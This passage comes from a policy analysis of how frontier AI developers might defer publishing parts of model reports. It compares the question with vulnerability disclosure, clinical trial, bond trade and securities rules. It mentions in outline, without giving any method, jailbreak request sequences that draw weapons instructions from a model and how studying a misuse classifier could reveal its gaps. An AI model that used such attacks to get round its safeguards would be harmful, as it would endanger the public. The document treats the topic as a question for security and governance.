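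A deferral would partly answer both objections. The developer would know when its secrecy ends and would have the method to itself until then. The legislature could keep Hattingh's exception for information that people need immediately, and reduce the uncertainty by listing the most common such items, as California did for fracking.

### Why dangerous detail needs different treatment

Suppose a tester finds a sequence of requests that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The developer has good reason to withhold the sequence, because publishing it could endanger the potential victims of an attack. A firm can give up a commercial claim to confidentiality whenever it likes, because a trade secret protects only its owner, but it should not be free to give up a security claim that protects other people.

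Time also affects the two kinds of harm differently. A commercial lead shrinks as rivals catch up, so it is reasonable to estimate a date by which it will be gone. The sequence of requests stays dangerous until someone fixes the flaw, which might take a week or prove impossible. If the release date were a year away, the public would wait 51 weeks too long for a flaw fixed in a week, and the developer would have to publish a working attack if the flaw couldn't be fixed.

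Release should therefore depend on conditions. The developer could publish the sequence after closing the flaw and checking that the same attack fails on other widely used models. The regulator should review the deferral claim at regular intervals and assess what an attacker could still do with the information. Until release, the regulator holds the full text, and other developers with the same flaw may need it too.

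The EPA already separates commercial grounds for withholding information from other grounds. A statute other than TSCA restricts who may see certain pesticide data, for reasons the EPA does not class as business confidentiality. That restriction still applies when the EPA uses the data under TSCA, even if TSCA gives them no commercial protection. Similarly, a developer whose commercial deferral has ended should still be able to withhold a passage that would help an attacker.

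Developers may present commercial secrets as security risks. A security claim has no release date, so a developer that wants permanent secrecy has an incentive to make one. To limit this, the authority should read the specific passage and require the developer to say what an attacker could do with it. Belfield gives the example of a developer arguing that naming the data centre where it trains a model would invite cyberattacks. He replies that this claim might fail because the largest data centres are increasingly obvious anyway, and satellite data can often reveal their energy sources.

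A developer can often publish the conclusion and withhold the detail. For example, Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security measures for a training run meet its commitments. The company would tell governments how it protects the model and which level it has reached on the five-level security scale defined by the research organisation RAND.

### Sorting the items in a model report

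The table applies the three questions to nine kinds of information about frontier models, with security grounds in the last column.

| Item | Who needs it now? | Commercial harm through rivals | Does the harm fade? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Users, governments and researchers, to judge the risk | Rivals learn what the model can do | The need decides | Publish now |
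| Evaluation methods | Readers need an outline to interpret the results | Rivals can copy an efficient method | Yes | Publish the outline now and defer the rest; withhold dangerous prompts on security grounds |
| Safeguards | Readers need to know what the safeguards cover and how often they fail | Rivals can copy the design | Yes, but the security risk may remain | Publish coverage and failure rates now; give the design to the regulator only |
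| Known failures | Users and other developers, to avoid harm | Little | The need decides | Publish the type and severity now; withhold the steps of an attack until a fix works |
| Incidents | People affected, and anyone exposed to the same problem | Little | The need decides | Publish what happened and the response now; withhold the steps of an attack |
| Internal deployment | The authority, which can act on it | Rivals learn about an unreleased model | Yes, mostly once the model is on sale | Give the authority the risk assessment now; defer publication |
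| Training compute | Readers need a rough figure | Rivals can estimate costs and capabilities | Yes | Publish a range now and defer the exact figure |
| Architecture | Few people outside the developer | Rivals can copy it | Usually | Defer it, or do not require it; never publish the weights |
| Training data | Readers need to know about dangerous content | Rivals learn about sources and methods | Usually | Publish dangerous categories now; defer sources and sizes; give lasting secrets to the regulator only |

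A developer that publishes its known failures and incidents may be embarrassed, lose customers or be sued. None of these harms comes from a rival using the information, so the developer has no commercial grounds for delaying publication. Requiring publication without delay would be a considerable change from the current state laws, which keep individual incident reports confidential.

Internal deployment is harder to decide. A developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it, and the public cannot avoid a risk by refusing to use a model that nobody is offering. But people outside the company could still be harmed if the model helped to cause a catastrophe, so the authority needs the risk assessment immediately. If the authority found a serious danger to the public, the answer to the first question would change and the developer would have to publish. Otherwise the developer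 can defer publication, but the deferral needs a fixed latest date because the developer might never release the model.

The authority should decide separately whether each passage may be deferred. For example, Belfield notes that knowing a model's training data contained biological sequences could help governments judge whether the model may have dangerous biological capabilities. The developer can disclose this without naming every supplier.

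### The four items

The fictional developer's model comes out on 1 March 2027, and its four items sort as follows.

- (a) The biological weapons score is due on 1 March 2027. Governments and customers need it to judge a serious risk, and the developer's main commercial fear, that customers will leave, does not count. The score might tell a malicious user that the model is worth trying, but it does not explain how to get past the safeguards.
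- (b) The developer may defer the details of the prompting and fine-tuning method, because rivals could use them and their value should fade. It must publish an outline on time. If particular prompts or training examples would help someone obtain dangerous answers, the developer withholds those on security grounds, and they stay confidential even after the release date for the rest.
- (c) The design of the misuse classifier is also valuable to rivals, but the security ground decides, since an attacker could study the design to find requests that the classifier misses. The regulator receives the design and reviews the claim periodically. The public learns on 1 March 2027 what the classifier screens for and how often it failed in tests.
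- (d) The developer may defer the exact training compute. It can meanwhile publish a range, as the EPA does with the amounts of a chemical that companies manufacture when a precise total would reveal confidential information. The range could be 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, for example.

A range for item (d) would let outsiders roughly perform a check that Belfield describes. Compute, training length, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent with one another, because capability tends to grow predictably with training resources. If a model trained with very high compute had a surprisingly low capability score, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it was tested adequately. The check would be useless if the range were too wide.

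### When a result means little without its method

Suppose item (a) is a low score. The developer publishes it, states that the model gives little help with biological weapons, and defers item (b) for a year. During that year, readers cannot tell whether the testing was adequate.

Chemical law has faced a similar problem, since a toxicity study is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which chemical was studied. Duvall (2018) argues that Congress intended the public to see health and safety studies while companies kept confidential chemical identities secret. Earthjustice read the act as keeping information from a study secret only if it is confidential and reveals a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Under this stricter reading, the chemical's name would often be public.

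Under the EPA's rules, a company that keeps a chemical's name secret must still provide a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable. The company may normally mask only one structural element, and must explain why if it wants to mask more. A developer could similarly describe a test without revealing how to reproduce the technique. It would say whether the testers fine-tuned the model, how much data and time they used, how many attempts they made at each task, and how an earlier model scored under the same method. Belfield's list of useful disclosures includes who carries out the evaluations, with what resources and over how many weeks, none of which would help a rival copy a technique.

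The outline matters most when the result is reassuring. If a developer relies on a low score to show that its model is safe, the authority should demand more detail about the method, because a low score does not establish what the model cannot do. A high score usually shows that the model can do at least that much, whatever the method, so people can act on it immediately.

Hattingh's example is harder because a competitor could reconstruct the test from its basic premise, so even an outline would give the secret away. The developer could keep its deferral in one of two ways. It could let an independent evaluator examine the full method and publish an opinion on whether the testing was adequate, although readers would have to trust the evaluator. Or it could run a second test with a method that is already public, and publish both scores. This would cost more, and the public test might be less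 sensitive, but outsiders could check it. If the developer accepts neither option, nobody else can assess its safety claim. The answer to the first question is then that somebody does need the method now, and the developer should publish it with the score.

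## Setting how long a deferral lasts

A deferral should last as long as rivals could use the information against the firm, but the public should still get the information in time to use it. Existing regimes allow deferrals of a day to ten years, largely because firms need the time for different purposes.

| Information | Period | When the clock starts | What the firm needs the time for |
|---|---|---|---|
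| Software vulnerabilities (Google's Project Zero) | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Report to the software's maker | Fixing the flaw |
| Large bond trades (EU) | One or two trading days for the price; up to two weeks for the volume of some instruments | The trade | Selling the bonds on |
| Clinical trials | Up to 30 months in the UK; formerly up to seven years in the EU | In the UK, the end of the trial | Developing the drug |
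| Chemicals (US, under TSCA) | Ten years, renewable | The firm's claim | Keeping a lead that may have no natural end |

### Deadlines for software vulnerabilities

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software reports it privately to the company (the vendor) and waits before publishing. Publishing immediately could help attackers, but if the researcher never publishes, the vendor may never fix the flaw. Researchers and vendors have years of experience with short deadlines. However, no law requires the researcher to publish, so the wait is not a confidentiality deferral, and its purpose is security rather than profit.

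Software vendors used to decide when flaws in their products could be made public. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, worked that way for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team then set a deadline of 90 days from its report to the vendor, which became the usual standard. If the vendor has no fix by then, Project Zero publishes the flaw anyway.

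From 2021 until November 2026, Google Project Zero followed its *90+30 policy*. A vendor that released a fix within 90 days got another 30 days before publication, so that users could install the fix. A vendor that was slightly late could get a 14-day grace period if it committed to releasing the fix within that time. Publication then followed on day 120 at the latest. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the policy set a deadline of seven days and a grace period of three.

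Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, with no grace period and no extra 30 days. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes three remaining exceptions. Flaws under active attack follow a separate Google policy, Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has already published the details, and a vendor may ask for publication. Hardware flaws may still get extra time in rare cases.

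The team shortened the period because software flaws no longer stay secret for as long. Language models help several people find the same flaw independently, and they help attackers identify a flaw from its fix. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. In another case, researchers agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days, but other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A freely downloadable model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

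Project Zero's figures are some evidence that deadlines make vendors faster. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline or within a grace period. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates. But Project Zero chose these two examples itself and has no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

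Vendors also used extra time when it was available. Of 1,927 flaws reported since Project Zero introduced grace periods in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within the 90-day deadline and another 238, about one in eight of the total, during the grace period. Some of these vendors had a monthly update due just after the deadline, and Project Zero had introduced the grace period for such cases.

Rewarding vendors for finishing early seems to have achieved little. Before 2021, Google's Project Zero waited the full 90 days before disclosing a vulnerability, even if the vendor had a fix much sooner, so a quick vendor's users had more time to install it. Project Zero's manager, Tim Willis, called this policy "simple, consistent and fair" in ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. But he later wrote that the team had not seen "a significant shift in patch development timelines",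 as The Verge Today's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs* reports.

Setting a deadline also doesn't provide the staff needed to meet it. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for only 629. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported first, even when other flaws were more severe.

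An AI developer with a deferred test method does not have this problem, because the text already exists and publishing it takes almost no work. The 90-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a commercial deferral should last. Project Zero shortened the period because independent discovery had become faster, and that reason is more relevant. An AI law could similarly let the authority shorten the standard period for new deferrals as rivals catch up faster.

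A sequence of requests that reliably produces weapons instructions is safer kept secret until the developer has fixed the underlying flaw than until a set date. Project Zero's new rule for software flaws no longer makes publication depend on a fix, partly because the team found several flaws a week and could no longer negotiate over each one. The team also defended publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that attackers would usually need much more work to use them. But the sequence of requests is ready to use, and an AI developer may not manage a fix, whereas software vendors nearly always do.

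Project Zero's practice of publishing early notices would also suit commercial deferrals without much change. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, the team would publish a notice naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. For example, Google Project Zero lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that it reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The listing is an interim record with an exact release date and no technical details.

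### How the EU defers the publication of bond trades

When a dealer buys a large block of bonds from a client, it usually wants to sell them on. If the trade became public at once, other traders would know the dealer had bonds to sell and could offer less for them, so the dealer might pay the client less or refuse the trade. EU law requires publication of bond trades but allows a delay for large trades and for bonds that rarely trade. ESMA (2024), the EU's financial markets regulator, says the aim is a high level of transparency that still protects dealers from undue risk.

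The length of the delay depends on how hard the bonds are to sell. A bond is liquid if traders can easily buy and sell it, which the regulator estimates from the total amount issued. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary of ESMA's plans, any corporate bond with an issue size of at least €500 million counts as liquid. The price of a large trade becomes public one trading day after the trade if the bond is liquid, and two trading days after if it is illiquid. ESMA had earlier proposed publication at the end of the same day, but changed the periods in its *MiFIR review Final Report* (2024).

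Price and volume can have different deferral periods. For exchange-traded commodities and notes, which are debt securities that track the price of something else, the price becomes public after two trading days, but the volume may stay secret for up to two weeks. This makes sense because other investors need recent prices to value their holdings, while competitors could use the volume to judge how much the dealer may still have to sell. An AI authority could also set different periods for parts of the same item. After three months, it might release how much data and time testers used for fine-tuning, and it might release the full recipe later.

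Dealers do not have to argue that disclosing a particular trade would harm them, because they can look up its category. This saves work and prevents special pleading, but firms then dispute the thresholds instead. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, wrote that because the regulation fixes the maximum periods, the size thresholds are "of paramount importance". ICMA (2025), another industry association, complained that the EU's issue-size thresholds were too low compared with the British ones. With a lower threshold, more bonds count as liquid, so dealers get shorter deferrals.

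For frontier AI, the equivalents of trade size and liquidity might be the cost of developing a method and the number of rivals that could soon develop it. But only the developer knows what its method cost, whereas a bond's issue size is public. An authority would do better to set a standard period for each kind of item, such as evaluation methods or training compute, because that requires no figures from the developer.

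### When the clock starts and stops

A rule can set the release date as a calendar date, as the end of a period that starts with an event, or as the earliest of several dates. These options differ in how much control the firm has over the date.

A calendar date is the hardest end point for the developer to move. If the authority defers the fictional developer's test method, item (b), until 1 March 2028, the developer can delay publication only by obtaining an extension or a new deferral. It might seek a new deferral by changing the method slightly for its next model and arguing that the old text would reveal the new method. To prevent this, the authority could count the period from the first model that the developer tested with substantially the same method. A calendar date can be unfair to the developer, however. If the developer postponed the model's launch from March to December 2027,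 it would have only three months of secrecy after launch.

Counting from an event avoids that unfairness but lets the firm influence the date, as a British sponsor can by changing when its trial ends. An AI developer could offer its model to a few customers as a "preview" and claim that the real release came later. The deferral should therefore run from the date any third party first gets access, which is also when a Californian model report is due. Project Zero's deadline is even harder to influence, because it runs from the date the team sends its report, which the vendor doesn't control.

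Choosing an event to end the deferral requires even more care. If secrecy lasted until the developer withdrew the model, the developer could prolong it by keeping the model running for a single customer. Ending the deferral when the developer releases a successor would have a similar weakness, because the developer decides whether a new model is a successor or an update.

A "whichever comes first" rule sets a latest date for disclosure and lists events that end the deferral sooner. Item (b) might become public after six months, or as soon as the developer or anyone else publishes the method. The developer could still argue that a rival's published method was not the same, but this could delay disclosure only until the latest date. Under a "whichever comes later" rule, every such dispute could extend the deferral without limit.

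The wording also has to be clear. Anthropic aims to publish details of the software flaws it finds after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or once a fix is out. These shorter periods apply from 1 January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI*. VulnCheck, a security company, argued that an earlier version of the policy, with a 90-day period, contradicted itself. It also counted 10 findings that Anthropic had not yet published after 90 days, a deadline Anthropic had set for itself. The policy allows a delay for compelling security reasons.

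### What each month of secrecy is worth

A simple calculation shows how the length of a deferral affects its value to the developer. The numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that keeping item (b) secret is worth $2 million a month when the model comes out, and that this monthly value halves every four months as rivals develop equally good methods. After t months, secrecy is worth 2 × (½)^(t/4) million dollars a month. Over all future time this adds up to 2 × 4 ÷ ln 2, or about $11.5 million, ignoring interest. A deferral of T months protects the following share of that total:

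share protected = 1 − (½)^(T/4)

The last column of the table adds the assumption that people use the model for 12 months after its release. It shows how long outsiders would have the test method while the model was still in use.

| Deferral period | Value protected | Share of total | Time left for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $4.7 million | 41% | 9 months |
| 6 months | $7.5 million | 65% | 6 months |
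| 12 months | $10.1 million | 87.5% | None |
| 30 months | $11.5 million | Over 99% | None |

The shares do not depend on the $2 million, so the authority needs to know only how fast the secret's value falls, not what it is worth in dollars. Under these assumptions, extending a deferral from 12 months to the 30 months allowed for British clinical trials would protect only another $1.4 million.

Readers may lose more than the table suggests, because developers replace their best models quickly. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, one every nine weeks on average. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model in about 11 months, or one every 12 weeks. Customers often keep using older models, so 12 months of use is a reasonable assumption. But even a three-month deferral would usually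 be too long for readers who want to check a model while it is still the developer's newest.

Suppose access to the method is worth $500,000 a month to readers while people use the model. The developer's monthly benefit from secrecy halves from $2 million to $1 million and then to $500,000, so it equals the readers' loss after eight months. Until then, each month of secrecy is worth more to the developer than it costs readers. Over the eight months, the developer gains $8.7 million and readers lose $4 million, a net benefit of $4.7 million.

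However, this calculation can also favour permanent secrecy. Once people stop using the model after 12 months, further delay is assumed to cost readers nothing, while the developer still gains a little. Keeping the method secret forever would then protect $11.5 million at a cost of $6 million, a net benefit of $5.5 million. But if the method remains worth even $100,000 a month to readers after the model falls out of use, eight months is again the best period. Readers are likely to keep benefiting in this way, because developers reuse their test methods and a flaw in an old method may affect the results for newer models.

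Nobody has measured what readers gain, and $500,000 a month could be far too low. If the method was inadequate and the model was dangerous, the harm from not knowing could outweigh any commercial benefit. The calculation is therefore useful only for methods whose details readers can do without for a while because they already have a good outline.

### Testing the four-month assumption

The assumption that the value halves every four months matters most, and data on how fast AI developers catch up with one another offer a rough check. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses this score to compare closed models, which only the developer can run or sell access to, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

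Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 index points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024.

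Tests of specific abilities also give longer lags. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that open models were about seven months behind on questions about furniture assembly, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch warns that its general estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

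Competitors with closed models catch up faster. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks. A company can overtake its own model, so these figures somewhat overstate how quickly rivals catch up.

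Four months is a plausible middle value, between roughly two months for the nearest competitor and seven for open models. These lags measure how long a rival takes to catch up, but the calculation needs the time until the secret loses half its value. If every rival caught up after four months and the secret then became worthless, a four-month deferral would protect all of its value rather than half. Treating the lags as halving times is therefore generous to the developer. The table shows the results if the value halves faster or more slowly than assumed.

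| Time for the value to halve | Protected by 6 months | Protected by 12 months | Protected by 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 87.5% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 months | 65% | 87.5% | Over 99% |
| 7 months | 45% | 70% | 95% |

### Why a capability lag is an imperfect measure

A rival can match a model's capabilities without learning how its developer tested it. Two companies may reach the same score with different data, more computation or a different design, and the slower company would still benefit from reading the other's methods. The time a rival takes to catch up could therefore be shorter than the time a secret keeps its value.

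A deferral could also last too long. An employee may take general know-how to a new job, or a university group may publish a similar test, long before any rival has an equally good model. The secret would then lose its value while the developer still led the index.

The value of confidential information does not always fall steadily. A technique that saves 5% of training costs becomes worth more as training runs become more expensive, until competitors find it. Knowing that an approach failed may stay useful to rivals for years, because it saves them from trying the same thing.

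A better measure would be the time until someone independently discovers the same method. Anand's eleven reports in six weeks are a crude example for a software flaw. An AI authority could collect this data by recording when a method similar to each deferred one first appeared in public. After a few years, it could use those records instead of capability scores to set deferral periods.

Until then, a reasonable standard period for evaluation methods is six months, or up to 12 months if a developer can show why its method will keep its value longer. Six months protects between 45% and 87.5% of the value under the assumptions in the table, and readers probably get the method while people still use the model. The fictional developer would publish item (b) by 1 September 2027. It could defer item (d), its exact training compute, for perhaps three months, until 1 June 2027, because readers already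 have a range and the figure will soon describe an older model. The 30 months allowed for clinical trials would be too long for either item.

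## Applying for and granting a deferral

Once a law has set a standard deferral period, someone must decide whether a particular passage qualifies. A regulator can approve each deferral in advance, the firm can decide for itself and explain later, or an official outside the regulator can decide. The US rule on contracts that listed companies must publish changed from advance approval to self-assessment in 2019.

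| Regime | Who decides | When the firm gives its reasons | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK clinical trials | The HRA | Before the normal deadline | Ten years from the end of the trial |
| EU inside information, Article 17(4) | The company | After publication | No fixed limit |
| US cyber incidents, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | The US Attorney General | Before the normal deadline | 120 days, unless the securities regulator grants more |
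| US contract exhibits since 2019 | The company | If the regulator's staff ask | No end date |

### Prior approval for British clinical trials

The British rules on deferrals are in regulation 25, which *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) added to the clinical trials regulations with effect from 28 April 2026. A sponsor must register its trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is earlier. It can apply to defer registration, or the publication of its results, by "stating why" it needs the delay.

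The authority may agree to a deferral "where they consider appropriate", and the regulation mentions commercially confidential information only as an example of a reason. Under its own stricter guidance, the HRA normally accepts no other reason. Neither text requires the sponsor to show that harm is likely or tells the HRA to weigh the harm against the public's interest in the results. The main limit on commercial requests is the HRA's stated expectation that they will come only from early-phase trials.

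Applying takes little work. The sponsor answers a question in its application to run the trial, and the decision arrives with the ethics committee's favourable opinion. If the sponsor applies later, it emails its reason, and the HRA must reply within 10 days and give the end date of any deferral. Regulation 25 does not specify what happens if the HRA misses this deadline. The same regulations treat some requests about drug labels as agreed if the sponsor hears nothing, so a sponsor whose deferral request goes unanswered cannot be sure whether it has been granted. An AI law should specify whether a request is granted or refused if the developer receives no reply by the deadline.

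Because the 30 months run from the end of the trial, the release date can move without a new decision. In the HRA's example, moving the end of the trial from 1 June 2027 to 1 January 2028 postpones publication by seven months, to 1 July 2030. The ten-year limit on all deferrals runs from the same event, so it would move from June 2037 to January 2038. The end date can move without the sponsor manipulating it. Kate Darwin of Quotient Sciences, which runs trials for drug developers, points out in *Countdown to Compliance* (2026), Citeline's summary of an industry webinar, that nobody knows the actual end date until the trial has finished.

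A sponsor that wants a longer deferral must email the HRA a justification at least 10 working days before the current one ends. Each extension adds 30 months, up to the ten-year limit. The HRA will not normally extend the deferral of registration, so after 30 months the public should learn what the trial tested, even if the results stay confidential.

Phase 1 trials that involve only healthy volunteers get the first 30 months of deferral automatically. The regulation would let the authority do this for every phase 1 trial, but the HRA requires a request if any participants are patients. *Transparency to Ensure Trust in Research*, by Collett, Yamazaki and colleagues from the HRA and the medicines regulator, supports the automatic deferral because these trials may reveal new drug mechanisms before the sponsor has protected them through intellectual property. The paper also argues that these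 trials have less impact on public health than later ones, since they do not aim to show that a drug works, and that sponsors want to know their secrets will be safe in the UK before they choose it. In return, the sponsor must publish an interim record on time and register the trial in full if it stops early for safety reasons.

### How much the approval filters out

The HRA's review seems to have stopped few claims, if any. Clive Collett, its head of policy, told the Citeline webinar that the HRA had never turned down a deferral request for a phase 1 trial. He was describing the system before April 2026, and sponsors of these trials may have had good reasons for their requests. But a sponsor that expects approval has no incentive to leave out a weak claim. The EU's trial system reportedly granted deferrals almost automatically too.

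Firms use deferrals heavily. About 60% of Quotient's phase 1 trials have one. Darwin expects the "vast majority" of sponsors to postpone publishing their results under the new rules, though she does not expect many more to postpone registration. This is the experience of one company, which helped design the earlier British deferral process.

The new rules also give the HRA fewer opportunities to reconsider. Sponsors previously had to renew a deferral every 12 months during the trial, again when it ended and once more a year later. A two-year trial therefore required about four decisions instead of one. The change saves work for both sides and reduces scrutiny little if the HRA was approving every renewal anyway. But under the older *Guidance for applicants using the deferral process* (2025), written for ISRCTN, the registry that publishes the interim records, the HRA expected full registration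 as soon as the reason for a deferral no longer held, and yearly renewals let it check regularly whether the reason still held.

A sponsor that applies for a deferral before its trial starts doesn't know the results, so it cannot be using commercial confidentiality as a pretext for hiding bad ones. Sponsors of healthy-volunteer trials can request the full 90 months at that stage. But sponsors can also apply up to 12 months after a trial ends, when they may know that the drug failed. A sponsor with a deferral can also publish early, so it could obtain deferrals for ten trials, publish the six with encouraging results and leave the other four until the deadline.

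An outsider could detect this pattern only by comparing many trials, and the public data for doing so are limited. HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) reports how many trials were registered and how many published results, but not how many deferrals were requested, granted or refused.

### What the British interim record leaves out

ISRCTN's *Guidance for applicants using the deferral process* (2026) describes each field of the interim record. The public sees the sponsor, the principal investigator, the planned number of participants, the dates and the basic design, such as whether the trial is randomised. The drug's name, the trial's aims and the outcomes it measures stay confidential. A neutral code replaces the trial's title, and each withheld field contains a standard sentence stating that full details will be provided "on or before the deferral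 expiry date".

The standard sentence does not give that date. A reader can add 30 months to the planned end of the trial, but the result will be wrong if the HRA has granted an extension or the sponsor has not updated the end date. The HRA's list of required contents doesn't include the release date either. The list does include a justification, but the standard sentences state only that the trial qualifies for a deferral, or that one has been requested or approved, without explaining what commercial harm the sponsor fears.

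These omissions would matter more for AI, because a reader would have to decide whether to rely on a model while part of the evidence was missing. An AI interim record should therefore give the release date as a calendar date and state the reason for the deferral in enough detail for a reader to dispute it.

### Self-assessment under Article 17(4)

Companies whose shares trade on EU markets must publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. Under Article 17(4) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company may delay publication on its own responsibility if it meets three conditions:

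- immediate publication would probably harm the company's legitimate interests;
- the information does not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same matter;
- the company can keep the information confidential.

The second condition changed on 5 June 2026. Before then, the delay had to be unlikely to mislead the public. Now the withheld information must not contradict the company's last statement. The new test is easier to apply because a regulator can compare the two directly. It is also narrower, because a company that has never commented on a subject meets the condition even if investors have drawn the wrong conclusion from its silence.

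The company does not need permission to delay publication. After it publishes the information, it must tell the national regulator about the delay and explain in writing how it met the conditions, although a member state may require the explanation only if the regulator asks for it. Under the EU's implementing rules of 2016, companies must also record when the information arose, when they decided to delay, who decided, and when they expected to publish. These records make it harder for a company to invent a justification afterwards.

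Article 17(4) sets no release date, so it is not a confidentiality deferral in the full sense. The delay ends when the conditions no longer hold, for instance when an accurate rumour shows that the secret has leaked. This makes sense for merger talks, whose length is hard to predict.

Self-assessment requires almost no work from the regulator at the start, and a company can act within hours. But the company judges its own claim, and the regulator reads the explanation only after the delay is over. Financial regulators can use market data to help find abuse. A jump in the share price on publication shows that the information was important, and trading records show whether insiders profited during the delay. AI safety information produces no comparable signal. If a developer wrongly withheld a test method for a year, publishing it might have no visible effect.

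The new second condition would still be useful in an AI law. If the fictional developer has told customers that its model gives little help with biological weapons, the developer should not be able to defer any passage that contradicts this, such as a note in item (b) that the score rose sharply each time the testers added training examples. The authority should keep the old test too, because a reassuring score published without its method can mislead readers even if it contradicts nothing.

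### Leaving the decision to the US Attorney General

A company listed in the United States must report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news to investors. The report is due four business days after the company decides the incident is material. The company can delay the report only if the Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing.

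The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay of up to 60 days is possible, but only for national security. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC. Commercial harm is never a ground for delay, so a company must publish even if it fears that its share price will fall or that customers will leave.

The test in the Justice Department's guidelines is whether publishing the report would be dangerous, not whether the attack was. Even a modest attack may be unsafe to announce if it exploited a flaw that nobody can yet fix and the announcement would point other attackers towards it, while a devastating attack may be safe to announce. The same distinction should be made for dangerous passages in a model report.

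At least two companies reported receiving such a delay in the rule's first two years. On 12 July 2024, AT&T disclosed the theft of customers' call and text records, twelve weeks after learning of it. It stated that the Justice Department had approved a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June. F5, which makes network equipment, disclosed a breach on 15 October 2025 after the department approved a delay on 12 September. Refusals are harder to count because a company that is refused a delay can file on time without mentioning that it asked.

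The small number of known delays suggests that the rule is hard to overuse, although few companies may have a plausible claim. An official who gains nothing from the company's silence must agree in writing within days. But investigators may prefer secrecy because it helps them watch the attackers, and the department might then support a delay that leaves the public worse off. The process also needs experts who can assess a technical claim almost immediately.

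Having a national security official decide on deferrals suits AI developers' security claims better than their commercial ones. Such an official can judge whether a sequence of prompts would help an attacker, but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether a rival would profit from a fine-tuning method.

### What changed when the SEC stopped approving redactions

Listed American companies must publish their important contracts as exhibits to their financial reports. Until 2019, a company that wanted to leave out a sensitive term, such as a price, had to apply to the SEC for confidential treatment. It submitted the full contract with its legal arguments, and if the staff agreed, the SEC issued an order keeping the term confidential for a set period.

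Since April 2019, companies have been able to make these redactions themselves. At first, the omitted term had to be immaterial to investors and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The company marks each omission with brackets and states at the start of the exhibit that it has omitted information. SEC staff can still ask for the full contract and a justification, but they do so after publication and only in selected cases.

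The change saved companies the cost of applying and saved the staff from reading every application. It also removed the end date, because redactions that companies make themselves stay in place indefinitely, whereas approved ones lapsed with the order. When an older order expired, the company could often refile the contract with its own redactions and keep secret a term that was about to become public.

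The SEC also loosened the standard. After a 2019 Supreme Court decision on freedom of information, it stopped asking whether disclosure would cause competitive harm and began asking whether the company treats the information as private or confidential. Nearly every company treats its contract terms that way, so the main limit on what a company can withhold is now the requirement that the term be immaterial.

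The resulting increase in redactions is harder to measure. Under the old system, each application produced an order that researchers could count. Researchers now have to search the exhibits for the brackets that mark redactions, and an increase could come from the end of the approval requirement, the looser standard or a change in the contracts themselves. Even a reliable count would not show how many redactions the staff would have refused.

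The state AI laws resemble the SEC's current system but offer less protection in one respect. The SEC's staff can demand the full contract, but no California authority has an explicit right to the full model report.

### A procedure for frontier AI

Securities regulators rely on self-assessment partly because thousands of companies must publish news quickly. Frontier AI has few developers. If six developers each released five models a year and applied to defer two items per model, the authority would receive 60 applications a year. That total rests on assumed numbers, but it is far fewer than the 1,346 British trials that received a favourable ethics opinion in 2024, according to the HRA. Developers also plan their model releases, so they can apply in advance.

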